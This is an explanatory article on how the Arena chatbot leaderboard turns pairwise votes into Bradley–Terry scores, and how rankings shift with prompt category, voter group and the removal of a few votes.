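# What a single chatbot leaderboard hides: how rankings of AI assistants vary by prompt, language and user

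## How does a chatbot leaderboard turn votes into one ranking?

A chatbot leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI assistants from best to worst. The assistants are large language models (LLMs), programs that write text in reply to a typed request, called a prompt. Most leaderboards test each model on a fixed set of questions with known answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses of such tests. Many everyday requests, such as writing a cover letter, have no single right answer, and fixed questions tend to end up in the text developers use to train their next model. The paper's alternative is a website where visitors enter their own prompts and pick the better of two answers.

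That site is now the largest of its kind. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under a group called LMSYS. It was later renamed LMArena, and since January 2026 it has been called Arena.

### One vote

A visitor types a prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before choosing a winner, declaring a tie or marking both answers as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this stops people from judging a model by its reputation. Because the platform chooses the pair, visitors also cannot decide to vote on a favourite. Arena has another mode in which visitors pick both models, but according to its *FAQ* those votes do not count towards the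 ranking.

Arena doesn't tell voters what "better" means. One person may reward accuracy and another brevity or a friendly tone, but their votes are recorded in the same way. Chiang and colleagues chose this design because they thought a large crowd was unlikely to follow one grading standard, while almost anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. They also found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is some evidence that people weren't voting carelessly.

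### From votes to scores

The obvious way to rank the models would be to count how often each one wins. But a model that has mostly met weak opponents would then look better than it is. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives every competitor one score and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two scores. If models A and B have scores a and b, then

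P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and the chance climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows. To make the numbers easier to read, Arena stretches them onto the scale that chess players know, multiplying each score by 400 / ln 10 (about 174) and adding a constant. On that scale the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. The leads that matter near the top of the table are far smaller. A 50-point lead gives about a 57% chance of winning, and a 25-point lead about 54%. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave every prediction the same, so an Arena score doesn't measure absolute quality. It also can't show that visitors found both answers bad.

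The scores come from a search by computer for the set of numbers under which the recorded votes are most probable. Each vote carries a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula had assigned to the actual outcome. When a model with a 91% chance wins, the penalty is about 0.1; when it loses, the penalty is 2.4. The best set of scores is the one with the smallest total penalty. (A tie can enter as an outcome halfway between a win and a loss.)

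The procedure can estimate how two models compare even if voters have never compared them directly. Suppose X beats Y in 60 of 100 votes, and Y beats Z in 60 of 100. Each result implies odds of 1.5 to 1, a lead of about 70 points. X then leads Z by about 141 points, and the formula predicts that X would win 69% of votes between them. If voters then compare X and Z directly and each wins half the time, no three scores can reproduce all three results, so the search finds the scores that fit them best overall.

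Until December 2023 the site used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. Elo suits people whose strength changes over the years, but a fixed version of a chatbot does not improve with practice. The site then switched to calculating the ratings from all the votes at once. This made the ratings significantly more stable and the margins of error more precise, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the blog post that announced the change.

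### Why some votes count for more

Arena does not show every pair of models equally often. The design in the 2024 paper favoured pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the draw is typically uniform, but new and leading models appear more often.

To correct for this unevenness, the 2024 method weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair would be chosen. If one pair has a chance of 1 in 100 and another a chance of 1 in 1,000, a vote on the rarer pair counts ten times as much. The fitted scores then approximate those that would result if every pair met equally often. The weighting matters because the Bradley–Terry formula fits the votes only approximately, so the scores depend on how much each pair counts. If the formula described the votes perfectly, any selection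 of pairs would lead to the same scores given enough votes.

Arena says that with this correction its scores stay unbiased however it sets the draw. But the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers there found rankings from Bradley–Terry, the underlying method, accurate only when every model had the same number of comparisons. They also warned that a new model could look stronger than it is. Weighting can remove a systematic bias, but it can't add information about a model with few votes. As a safeguard, Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, according to its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

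These weights deal with which models meet. They do nothing about which prompts people type or which people turn up.

### Margins of error and tied ranks

Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval. If Arena collected its votes many times, from similar visitors with similar prompts, 95% of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of votes would give. The interval narrows as a model receives more votes. A model with 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents would have a margin of roughly 20 points either way, by ordinary sampling arithmetic.

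Overlapping intervals make exact ranks doubtful, so Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks each model could hold. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above the given model's interval. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of the given model's interval.

On 5 December 2025, for example, a Google model led LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) with a score of 1491 ± 7, ahead of an xAI model with 1481 ± 7 and an Anthropic model with 1471 ± 8. The Google model's score interval ran from 1484 to 1498. The xAI model's interval reached 1488, so it might really have been first, but the Anthropic model's reached only 1479. The Google model's rank spread was therefore 1 to 2, while the Anthropic model's was 2 to 6. Arena calls two models tied when their rank spreads overlap. This is a loose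 test, because it counts the Google and Anthropic models as tied on the grounds that either could be second, even though their score intervals do not overlap.

Chiang and colleagues compute these intervals with the "sandwich" estimate of variance, which remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. In that case, the interval surrounds the best compromise score. A narrow interval therefore shows that Arena has plenty of votes, but it isn't evidence that voters agree or that a model does equally well on everything people ask.

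### The board in November 2026

On 22 November 2026, the overall text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes. In January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes and about 50 models. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to the published scores. The words after the model names are settings for how much computation the model spends on an answer.

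| Place | Model | Arena score | Leader's chance of beating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, High (Google) | 1,527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon, High (Google) | 1,520 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon, xHigh (Google) | 1,512 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder, Max (Meta) | 1,512 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, High (Anthropic) | 1,507 | 53% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7, High (Anthropic) | 1,501 | 54% |
| 15 | Muse Spark 1.2, xHigh (Meta) | 1,493 | 55% |

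The leader would lose to the fifteenth-place model in about 45 of 100 votes, so the fourteen-place gap makes the difference between them seem much larger than it is.

### What the average is an average of

The most important assumption of the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena uses it, is that each chatbot has one score, whoever is voting and whatever they have asked. Votes on a request to repair a program in English and on a request for a birthday poem in German count toward the same score. Arena adds some correction terms to the formula, for example for the style of an answer, but these adjust the predicted chance of a win and still leave each chatbot with a single score.

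The result is a pooled ranking, fitted to all the votes together. It amounts to a kind of average, and the weights in that average are the shares of different prompts and different people among the site's votes. Nobody set those shares to match the needs of the public at large. In the data to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with no other language above 2%. On the November 2026 board, Arena (2026) filed 3,086,586 votes, a third of the total, under "Software & IT Services". (Arena publishes separate boards for such categories.)

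The prompt mix, meaning the shares of different kinds of prompt, can also shift when Arena changes its procedures. In March 2026 Arena began to turn 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into blind comparisons partway through, and from 12 May it counted the resulting votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that these votes lean towards longer and harder prompts, coding and following detailed instructions, and that scores might move slightly as older votes of this kind were added. Arena also found that the votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, and it corrected for both biases. It reported no correction for the change in the prompt mix, so a model's score can change without any change to the model. That choice is defensible, since no one has established what the right mix would be.

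An early method for catching suspicious voters also assumes a common standard. Chiang and colleagues proposed comparing each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flagging visitors whose pattern was improbable. This test could also flag a visitor with sincere but unusual tastes.

### Why the ranking matters, and who pays for it

Developers care about their place on the board. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised to please human voters. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and announced a change to its rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that the version Meta released ranked lower because it lacked this tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

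Buyers use the board to choose between products, and their interest has turned Arena into a business. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives laboratories and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with its visitors. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* attributes part of the demand to companies that wanted help finding the model that worked best for their own internal needs, which a general ranking does not settle. Annualized revenue rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million in June, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report of that October's funding round. Arena says it has tens of millions of visitors a month. It describes itself as a neutral third party, though its customers include laboratories whose models it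 ranks.

### The dispute over equal treatment

The best-known criticism of Arena is that it treats developers unequally. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few large companies could test many variants in private and publish only the best result; Meta had 27 variants on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4. Picking the highest of many noisy scores raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. In its experiment, training on more Arena data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of its authors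 work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the board, as the paper acknowledges.

Arena replied that its rules on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants added about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said this advantage faded as new votes came in. It dismissed the training result as irrelevant to its own leaderboard because the result came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an LLM instead of human voters. It said it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to give visitors a better experience.

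Arena now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release, and it keeps a public list of retired models. It has not adopted the first recommendation of Singh and colleagues, to publish every private result, so developers may still test several variants and withdraw them. This matters more for ranks than for scores. A model with an 11-point advantage wins less than 52% of votes, a difference a user would never notice, but 11 points separate third place from tenth on the November 2026 board.

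Giving every developer the same number of private tests and the same share of the data would answer this complaint, but the leaderboard would still give each model one score, averaged over the prompts and people that the site happens to attract. A model could still rank first overall even if many of those people preferred another, or if another did better on whole classes of prompts.

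## What can one score hide, and how would it show in the votes?

Two people who compare the same pair of chatbots can disagree for different reasons. A leaderboard would need a different fix for each reason, but Arena's pooled ranking counts their votes the same way regardless.

### Three reasons why votes differ

Voters disagree partly because models are good at different tasks. One model may write better code and another better poems, so two visitors with identical tastes will vote differently if one asks for code and the other for a poem. Separate rankings for code and poetry would resolve this disagreement.

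People also want different things from the same prompt. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) describe one user who likes concise answers for some tasks and detailed explanations for others, and another user with the opposite preferences. Sorting prompts into finer categories doesn't help, because these two users would disagree even about answers to the same prompt. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue that a single quality score can systematically misrepresent such users.

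People also differ in how well they can judge an answer. If a chatbot explains a tax rule fluently but gets it wrong, an accountant will notice and vote for the other answer, while many laypeople won't. They all want a correct answer, so there is a case for giving the accountant's vote more weight. That would be hard to defend if the voters merely liked different styles. Laypeople who can't tell which answer is right will split about evenly, which makes the better model's lead smaller. If a confident tone sways them, they may even put the worse model ahead.

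The votes alone rarely show why groups of voters prefer different models. If voters over 55 favour different models from voters under 30, the two groups may ask about different subjects, like different styles, or be knowledgeable about different topics. Researchers can separate these explanations only by holding something fixed. Comparing the age groups on the same prompts removes the difference in subjects, and questions with checkable answers show how well each group judges.

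### Two groups behind one number

Heterogeneity is a systematic difference between groups of votes in which model wins, beyond what chance would produce. A small example shows how much of it one score can hide. Suppose that model X writes short answers and model Y long ones. Type 1 users like short answers. They cast 60% of the votes and prefer X to Y 80% of the time. Type 2 users cast the other 40% and prefer Y 80% of the time, so they choose X in 20% of their votes. X's share of all the votes is then

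0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

On Arena's scale, winning 56% of votes means a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.56 / 0.44), or about 42 points. That is more than the 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place on the November 2026 board. But in the example, type 1 users favour X by about 241 points and type 2 users favour Y by the same amount, so no user has a 42-point preference. Two users in five would be better off with Y, the lower-ranked model.

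If the shares are swapped, so that type 2 users cast 60% of the votes, X wins only 44% and Y leads by 42 points. The models and the users' tastes are the same as before, so the order depends entirely on which type of user casts more votes.

The table adds two other populations for comparison.

| Population | Type 1 users choose X | Type 2 users choose X | X's share of all votes | Pooled lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
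| Divided, 60% type 1 | 80% | 20% | 56% | X by 42 |
| Divided, 40% type 1 | 80% | 20% | 44% | Y by 42 |
| Uniform | 56% | 56% | 56% | X by 42 |
| Same order, different strength, 60% type 1 | 80% | 60% | 72% | X by 164 |

In the uniform population, everyone slightly prefers X, and the pooled score describes each person correctly. The divided population with 60% type 1 users has the same pooled score. More votes wouldn't distinguish the two populations, because X would still win 56% of the votes in both, even with ten million votes.

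Pooling hides less when the groups agree on the order. In the last row, type 2 users also prefer X, though only 60% of the time, a lead of about 70 points. The pooled lead of 164 points is too large for them and too small for type 1 users, but anyone who follows the ranking still gets the model they prefer. Changing the shares can't put Y ahead, because the pooled lead always stays between 70 and 241 points. Rank reversal, where one group of votes puts X above Y and another puts Y above X, therefore matters most to someone choosing a chatbot. Evidence that the size of the gap differs between groups doesn't establish that the order reverses.

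### Why averaging pulls scores together

Pooling votes averages win rates, which do not rise in proportion to scores. A 241-point lead gives an 80% chance of winning, but doubling it to 482 points raises the chance only to 94%, because a chance can never pass 100%. A strong preference therefore adds less to the average win rate than its size in points would suggest.

Suppose half the voters favour X by 400 points, which means they choose it 91% of the time, and the other half are indifferent. X then wins 70% of all votes, a lead of about 151 points, which is less than the 200-point average of the two groups' leads. When groups have opposite preferences, as in the divided population, their votes cancel each other out, which usually shrinks the gap much more. Nearly equal scores may therefore mean that everyone finds the models nearly equal, or that people have strong but opposite preferences.

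The flattening can reverse the order of two models. Suppose 30% of voters favour model X by 800 points and 70% favour model Y by 200. The average preference is 100 points in favour of X (0.3 × 800 − 0.7 × 200). But the first group chooses X 99% of the time and the second chooses it 24% of the time, so X wins about 47% of votes and the pooled ranking puts Y ahead by 24 points.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this problem in the training of chatbots, where developers often fit one Bradley–Terry model to the preferences of many people. They call the result a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain the votes but may belong to nobody. They also prove that one comparison per person isn't enough to find the option with the highest average benefit, however many people take part. Under one setting of their model, a user who finds one answer as good as possible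 and the other worthless picks the good one 99.3% of the time. Even so, for some populations, no voting rule that uses one vote per person can achieve more than about 40% of the best possible average benefit. This is a worst case over all imaginable populations, so we can infer little from it about how far Arena's ranking is off.

It also rests on a debatable reading of the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person who chooses X 99% of the time counts as caring more about the difference than one who chooses it 76% of the time. But people may reliably notice a difference that hardly matters to them. Aiyer and Shao, who also study average benefit, take no position on whether it is the right basis for a ranking.

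### Telling a real split from chance

With two models, a single score gap can reproduce any win rate, so the pooled votes give no hint of a split among voters. With three models, the pooled votes sometimes reveal one. Suppose half the voters favour X over Y by 241 points and Y over Z by another 241, while the other half are indifferent to all three. X then beats Y in 65% of votes, as Y does Z. From those results the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that X will beat Z 78% of the time, but the true figure is 72%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of groups, even when each group follows its own. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when such a model can represent a set of preferences. Some mixtures even produce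 a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

A poor fit only hints at a split, however, because everyone might share some quirk in how they compare X with Z. Four other tests check for the split more directly.

**Held-out votes.** A researcher can set aside, for example, a fifth of the votes and fit both the pooled ranking and the subgroup rankings to the rest. Whichever predicts the held-out votes more accurately is better. Accuracy is usually measured by the penalty from Arena's own fitting procedure, where lower is better. Predicting 50-50 odds on every vote scores 0.693. In the divided population, the pooled ranking would score 0.686, barely better than that, and separate rankings for the two types of voter would score 0.500. In the uniform population, splitting the voters would not improve the predictions.

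The votes must be new because separate rankings have more scores to adjust, so they can always match the votes used to fit them at least as well as a single ranking can, even if the groups are meaningless. Better prediction also requires knowing which group each vote belongs to. Arena can record a prompt's language, but it may have no label for a preference for short answers.

Small groups give extreme results by chance. Even if everyone prefers X to Y 56% of the time, about one group of 50 votes in six will show Y ahead. Across groups of this size, the estimated gap will typically range from about 55 points in favour of Y to about 145 in favour of X. To see how much rankings differ by chance, a researcher can shuffle the group labels many times, keeping the group sizes the same, and compare the rankings of the resulting random groups. To be more than chance, the difference between the real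 groups should be larger than nearly all of the shuffled differences. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) includes random groups in its study of languages, but it scores each ranking on the same votes used to fit it.

Asking each person to compare X and Y twice can reveal a divided population even when nobody knows what the groups are. In the divided population, a person's two choices match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), because each person leans firmly one way. In the uniform population, they match 51% of the time (0.56² + 0.44²). About 65 people voting twice would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, whereas ten million people voting once each could not reveal it.

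Each repeat has to be a separate judgement. Someone who sees the same two answers again may remember their earlier choice, so each comparison needs new answers, preferably to a new prompt of the same kind. If the kind of prompt changes too, the test can't separate the person's tastes from the models' strengths.

Two votes per person can reveal a split among users, but they aren't enough to rank models by average preference. Aiyer and Shao show that one vote per person reveals only the average win rate, a second reveals how widely people's win rates vary, and each further vote adds one more detail about their distribution. For any fixed number of votes per person, two populations can produce the same pattern of votes but have opposite average preferences. The number of votes needed per person grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit between two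 models, so halving Δ adds a roughly constant number of votes. A simpler method, which estimates each person's preference and averages the estimates, needs at least about four times as many votes per person whenever Δ halves.

The average number of comparisons each person has to make can be small. One of the paper's methods draws the number of repeats for each person at random, usually choosing a small number, and gives extra weight to the rare long runs. In simulations with five models, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task. The voters were all simulated, some using Arena data, so the experiments don't show how real people behave when asked to vote again.

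Most of Arena's votes come from people who don't stay long. Aiyer and Shao note that 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. With about 50 models, there were about 1,225 possible pairs, so few users can have compared the same pair twice. To get repeat comparisons, Arena would have to deliberately show users the same pair again.

Suppose a model ranks third overall and tenth for German prompts. Third and tenth place were only 11 points apart on the November 2026 board, less than the margin of error for a model with 1,000 votes, so random error could easily account for the drop. The right check is an interval for the change in rank. To compute it, a researcher can redraw the votes at random with replacement, refit both rankings, record the change in rank and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, and if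 it includes zero, the drop may be chance. It is best to redraw voters, each with all their votes, rather than separate votes, because one person's votes tend to resemble one another.

Confidence intervals don't prevent the false positives that come from making many comparisons. Someone who tests 1,000 combinations of models and groups at the 5% level should expect about 50 apparent differences even if none is real. A reversal found by searching through groups needs confirmation in new votes.

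### How many votes a comparison needs

The closer two models are, the more votes it takes to tell them apart. After n votes directly comparing two nearly equal models, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is about 0.98 / √n. A 20-point lead gives a 52.9% chance of winning, 2.9 percentage points above one half. It takes about 1,200 votes for the margin to shrink to that size.

With 1,200 votes, the chance of success is still only 50%, because the observed win rate falls below its true value about half the time. An 80% chance takes roughly twice as many votes. The table ignores ties.

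| True gap | Chance that the better model wins | Votes for the margin to equal the gap | Votes for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 190 | 380 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 50 | 100 |
| 241 points | 80.0% | 11 | 20 |

Once the groups are known, finding a large split such as the one in the two-group example therefore takes far fewer comparisons than finding a small one. A researcher needs at least 1,200 direct comparisons from each group to establish that X leads by 20 points in one and Y leads by 20 in the other. Telling whether two groups' gaps differ by 20 points takes about 2,300 from each, because both gaps are uncertain.

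Arena has 9.2 million votes, but its 427 models form about 91,000 pairs, so an even spread would give each pair about 100 votes, before any division by language or kind of prompt. In practice, leading models are compared more often, and many older models were never compared with the newest. The Bradley–Terry model fills these gaps with indirect comparisons, but this relies on the assumption in question, that one set of scores holds for all the votes involved. A subgroup ranking relies on the same assumption within its group.

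### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Removing a handful of votes can change which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. They estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to check the result. Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

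In both of those votes, the second-placed version lost to a much weaker model. One visitor asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote moves a score more when its outcome had a lower predicted chance. When the researchers used GPT-5.1 to judge which answer a typical user would have chosen, it picked the GPT-4 answer both times. The visitors may have judged badly, or they may have wanted something that GPT-5.1 did not account for.

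Huang and colleagues also ran the same test on Arena's image, web development and search collections, on data from two sports, and on MT-Bench, in which mostly graduate students judged answers to 80 designed questions.

| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
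| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The authors suggest that expert judges and careful questions made MT-Bench steadier. It also had only six models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the judges.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to adding votes and reversing the outcomes of existing ones. On the same 57,477 votes, their method changed the leader by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. Removing two is enough, so these searches don't always find the smallest set, and a ranking may be more fragile than either paper reports.

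These are worst cases, in which the researchers choose the votes for their effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. In the other collections, the leader kept first place every time. Oyarhoseini and colleagues likewise found that 30 random changes barely moved the ranking. Thirty chosen reversals had more effect. The top place was fragile, but judging by the rank correlation they report, only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order.

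Allowing for uncertainty makes rankings harder to change, up to a point. Under Arena's rule that models with overlapping intervals can share a rank, Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes to change the set of models in first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested what it took for a lower-ranked model to overtake a higher-ranked one by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. Across their seven datasets, this took on average about 13 times as many changes as swapping the two.

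The percentages also need care, because with more votes a smaller lead can be statistically significant, and removing a smaller share of the votes can overturn it. If two models have met n times and the winner's lead is just large enough to be significant, the winner has about 1.96 × √n more wins than its rival. Removing that many of its wins would erase the lead. That is about 68 votes (5.7%) out of 1,200, but only 0.2% of a million.

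For the same reason, fragility is poor evidence of heterogeneity. Two models that everyone finds almost equal will swap places after a few votes are deleted, even if all voters have the same tastes. Rankings from the basketball data are similarly fragile, and they involve no voters. When Huang and colleagues removed all votes involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena, changing the leader required 38 deletions instead of two, which suggests that the narrow gap was the main cause of the fragility.

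A stable ranking can still hide a deep split. If the divided population with 60% type 1 users casts 10,000 votes, X wins 5,600 and Y 4,400. To bring the two level, someone would have to remove 1,200 of X's wins, or 12% of all votes. The ranking would pass any of these fragility tests, yet 40% of the voters would get the model they like less if they followed it.

A lead can be fragile because groups with opposite preferences are about equal in size, so their votes cancel and leave a pooled gap near zero. Running the deletion test within each group would help to identify such a case. If X leads firmly in one group and Y in the other, the near-tie comes from pooling their votes. If the lead is just as fragile within each group, the models may simply be close.

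## How much do rankings change with the kind of prompt?

Arena already splits its votes by kind of prompt, so this variation in rankings is the easiest to check. The order of models changes a good deal near the top of the table but much less across the whole table. On 22 November 2026, a Google model led for software questions and an Anthropic model led for creative writing.

### How Arena sorts prompts

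Arena's text leaderboard has several categories, including coding, mathematics, creative writing, hard prompts, expert prompts and long queries. For each category, Arena fits the scores again using only votes on that kind of prompt, which gives a subgroup ranking.

A prompt counts as a long query based on its length alone. For most other categories, a language model classifies the prompts. When the hard-prompts category began in 2024, the model checked each prompt for seven traits, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge, and a prompt with at least six of them counted as hard. Labels are assigned separately, so one prompt can have several. For example, a long request to prove that a sorting program always finishes could count as coding, mathematics, a hard prompt and a long query, and a vote on it would then affect all four rankings.

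Coding now accounts for a larger share of the votes behind the pooled ranking. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues counted 280,000 coding votes among 1.5 million, or 19%. For the models leading in mid-October 2026, the share was about a quarter, judging by the vote counts in a weekly summary of Arena's boards from the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026).

Arena also runs separate boards, each with its own votes, for web development, search, documents, images, video and agents (models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps). On the web development board, WebDev, visitors judge working programs. Willison's *WebDev Arena* describes the early version, in which two models write code for the same request and the site runs both programs side by side so that the visitor can choose between them. The board has since added what Arena (2026) calls agentic coding workflows, which involve several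 steps of reasoning and tool use.

### Four boards side by side

The table below shows four models whose ranks differ widely from column to column. The overall and WebDev columns come from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the summary for 23–29 November. The other two come from Arena's software and creative writing boards of 22 November. The table uses Software & IT Services in place of coding, a narrower category whose latest standings with margins of error date from October.

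| Model | Overall text | Software & IT | Creative writing | WebDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1st: 1,527 ± 10 (4,255 votes) | 1st: 1,549 | 4th: 1,518 | 4th: 1,769 ± 15 (2,091 votes) |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 4th: 1,512 ± 6 (17,102 votes) | 3rd: 1,545 | 12th: 1,488 | Not in top 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 8th: 1,502 ± 8 (5,842 votes) | Not in top 15 | 1st: 1,525 | 1st: 1,822 ± 15 (2,159 votes) |
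| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Not in top 15 | 15th: 1,527 | Not in top 15 | 6th: 1,764 ± 8 (9,541 votes) |

Scores from different Arena boards aren't directly comparable, because Arena fits each board separately, with its own arbitrary constant and its own set of opponents. IT之家 warns against comparing scores across boards for this reason. For example, Fable 5.2 scores 1,822 on WebDev and 1,502 overall, but these scores don't show that it is better at building websites than at chatting. Readers can compare the order of the models across boards. They can also roughly compare one model's lead over another, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the constant.

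The choice of leaderboard can matter a lot. None of OpenAI's models was in the top fifteen overall, but four were in the top ten on the WebDev leaderboard. A company choosing a model to build websites would have missed all four if it had looked only at the overall top fifteen.

The October boards had a similar split. In the week of 12–18 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the overall board (1,525 ± 9) and the coding board (1,562 ± 17), but it came ninth on WebDev (1,678 ± 15), 135 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the overall board, Argon was 18 points ahead of Opus 5.5.

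Some of that change came from the models' settings. Opus 5.5 ran at "High" on the text board and at "Max", which allows more computation, on WebDev, while Argon ran at "High" on both. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, appeared on WebDev at two settings and scored 59 points more at the higher one. A similar gain for Opus 5.5 would explain less than half of the 135 points.

### Which reversals are more than chance?

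Carbon and Fable 5.2 are a clearer case. Carbon leads by 25 points overall, and Fable 5.2 leads by 53 on WebDev. The two models' combined margin of error is about 13 points overall and 21 on WebDev, so chance doesn't readily explain either lead. The settings can't explain the switch either, since Fable 5.2 had the higher setting on the text board, where it did worse.

But WebDev differs from the text board in more than its prompts. Visitors to a text chat may read a program without running it, whereas on WebDev they see whether it works. The two boards may also attract different people. Even rankings that are both labelled "coding" have had different leaders. Argon led the text board's coding category in October, while Fable 5.2 led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks agents on coding work, by 107 points in November.

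Comparing two categories of the text board is a fairer test, because both use the same voting method. Muse Wonder leads Fable 5.2 by at least 18 points on software, where Fable 5.2 ranks below fifteenth, but trails it by 37 points on creative writing.

The category pages give no margins of error for these scores, but they can be estimated from the number of votes. Creative writing has about a sixth of all votes. If these two models have the usual share, their margins there are about two and a half times as wide as on the overall board, and the margin for the gap between them is about 25 points. For software, that margin is about 17 points. Both leads exceed their margins, though the software lead only just does. This suggests a real rank reversal, but the pair was picked for its contrast from hundreds of possible pairs, so the result needs checking against new votes.

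The pair also shows how much the pooled ranking depends on the mix of prompts. Muse Wonder leads by 10 points overall but trails by 37 on creative writing, which makes up 16% of the votes. If leads average in proportion to votes, which is close enough for gaps this small, it must lead by about 19 points on everything else. The two models would tie if creative writing made up about 34% of the votes, and a larger share would reverse their order.

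### Do all the boards measure the same thing?

If the same kind of quality determined performance in every category, the categories would rank the models in much the same order. Rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

I compare creative writing with software because few prompts are likely to belong to both categories. Comparing either with the overall board would partly compare the same votes. Arena's creative writing and software pages both give ranks for 313 models without complete cost data, most of them older. Across these models, the correlation between the two sets of ranks is about 0.95. If the scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, about nine in ten pairs of models are in the same order on both boards.

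A model that writes good stories is usually also good at answering software questions, at least compared with the whole field. This is the best evidence that a single score measures something real. The choice of leaderboard hardly matters when comparing a leading model from 2026 with one from 2023.

The correlation is so high partly because the list includes both current models and models from 2023, such as LLaMA-13B, which are near the bottom for every purpose. Some models still rank very differently from one purpose to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 61st for creative writing and 132nd for software, while IBM's small Granite 4.2 3B is 335th for creative writing and 261st for software.

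These moves also seem to depend on the type of model. Several small or fast models rank higher for software than for creative writing, among them GPT-5 nano (246th against 307th) and gpt-oss-20b (256th against 314th). Some older flagship models do the opposite, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose later version is 259th for software and 179th for creative writing. Chance errors would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

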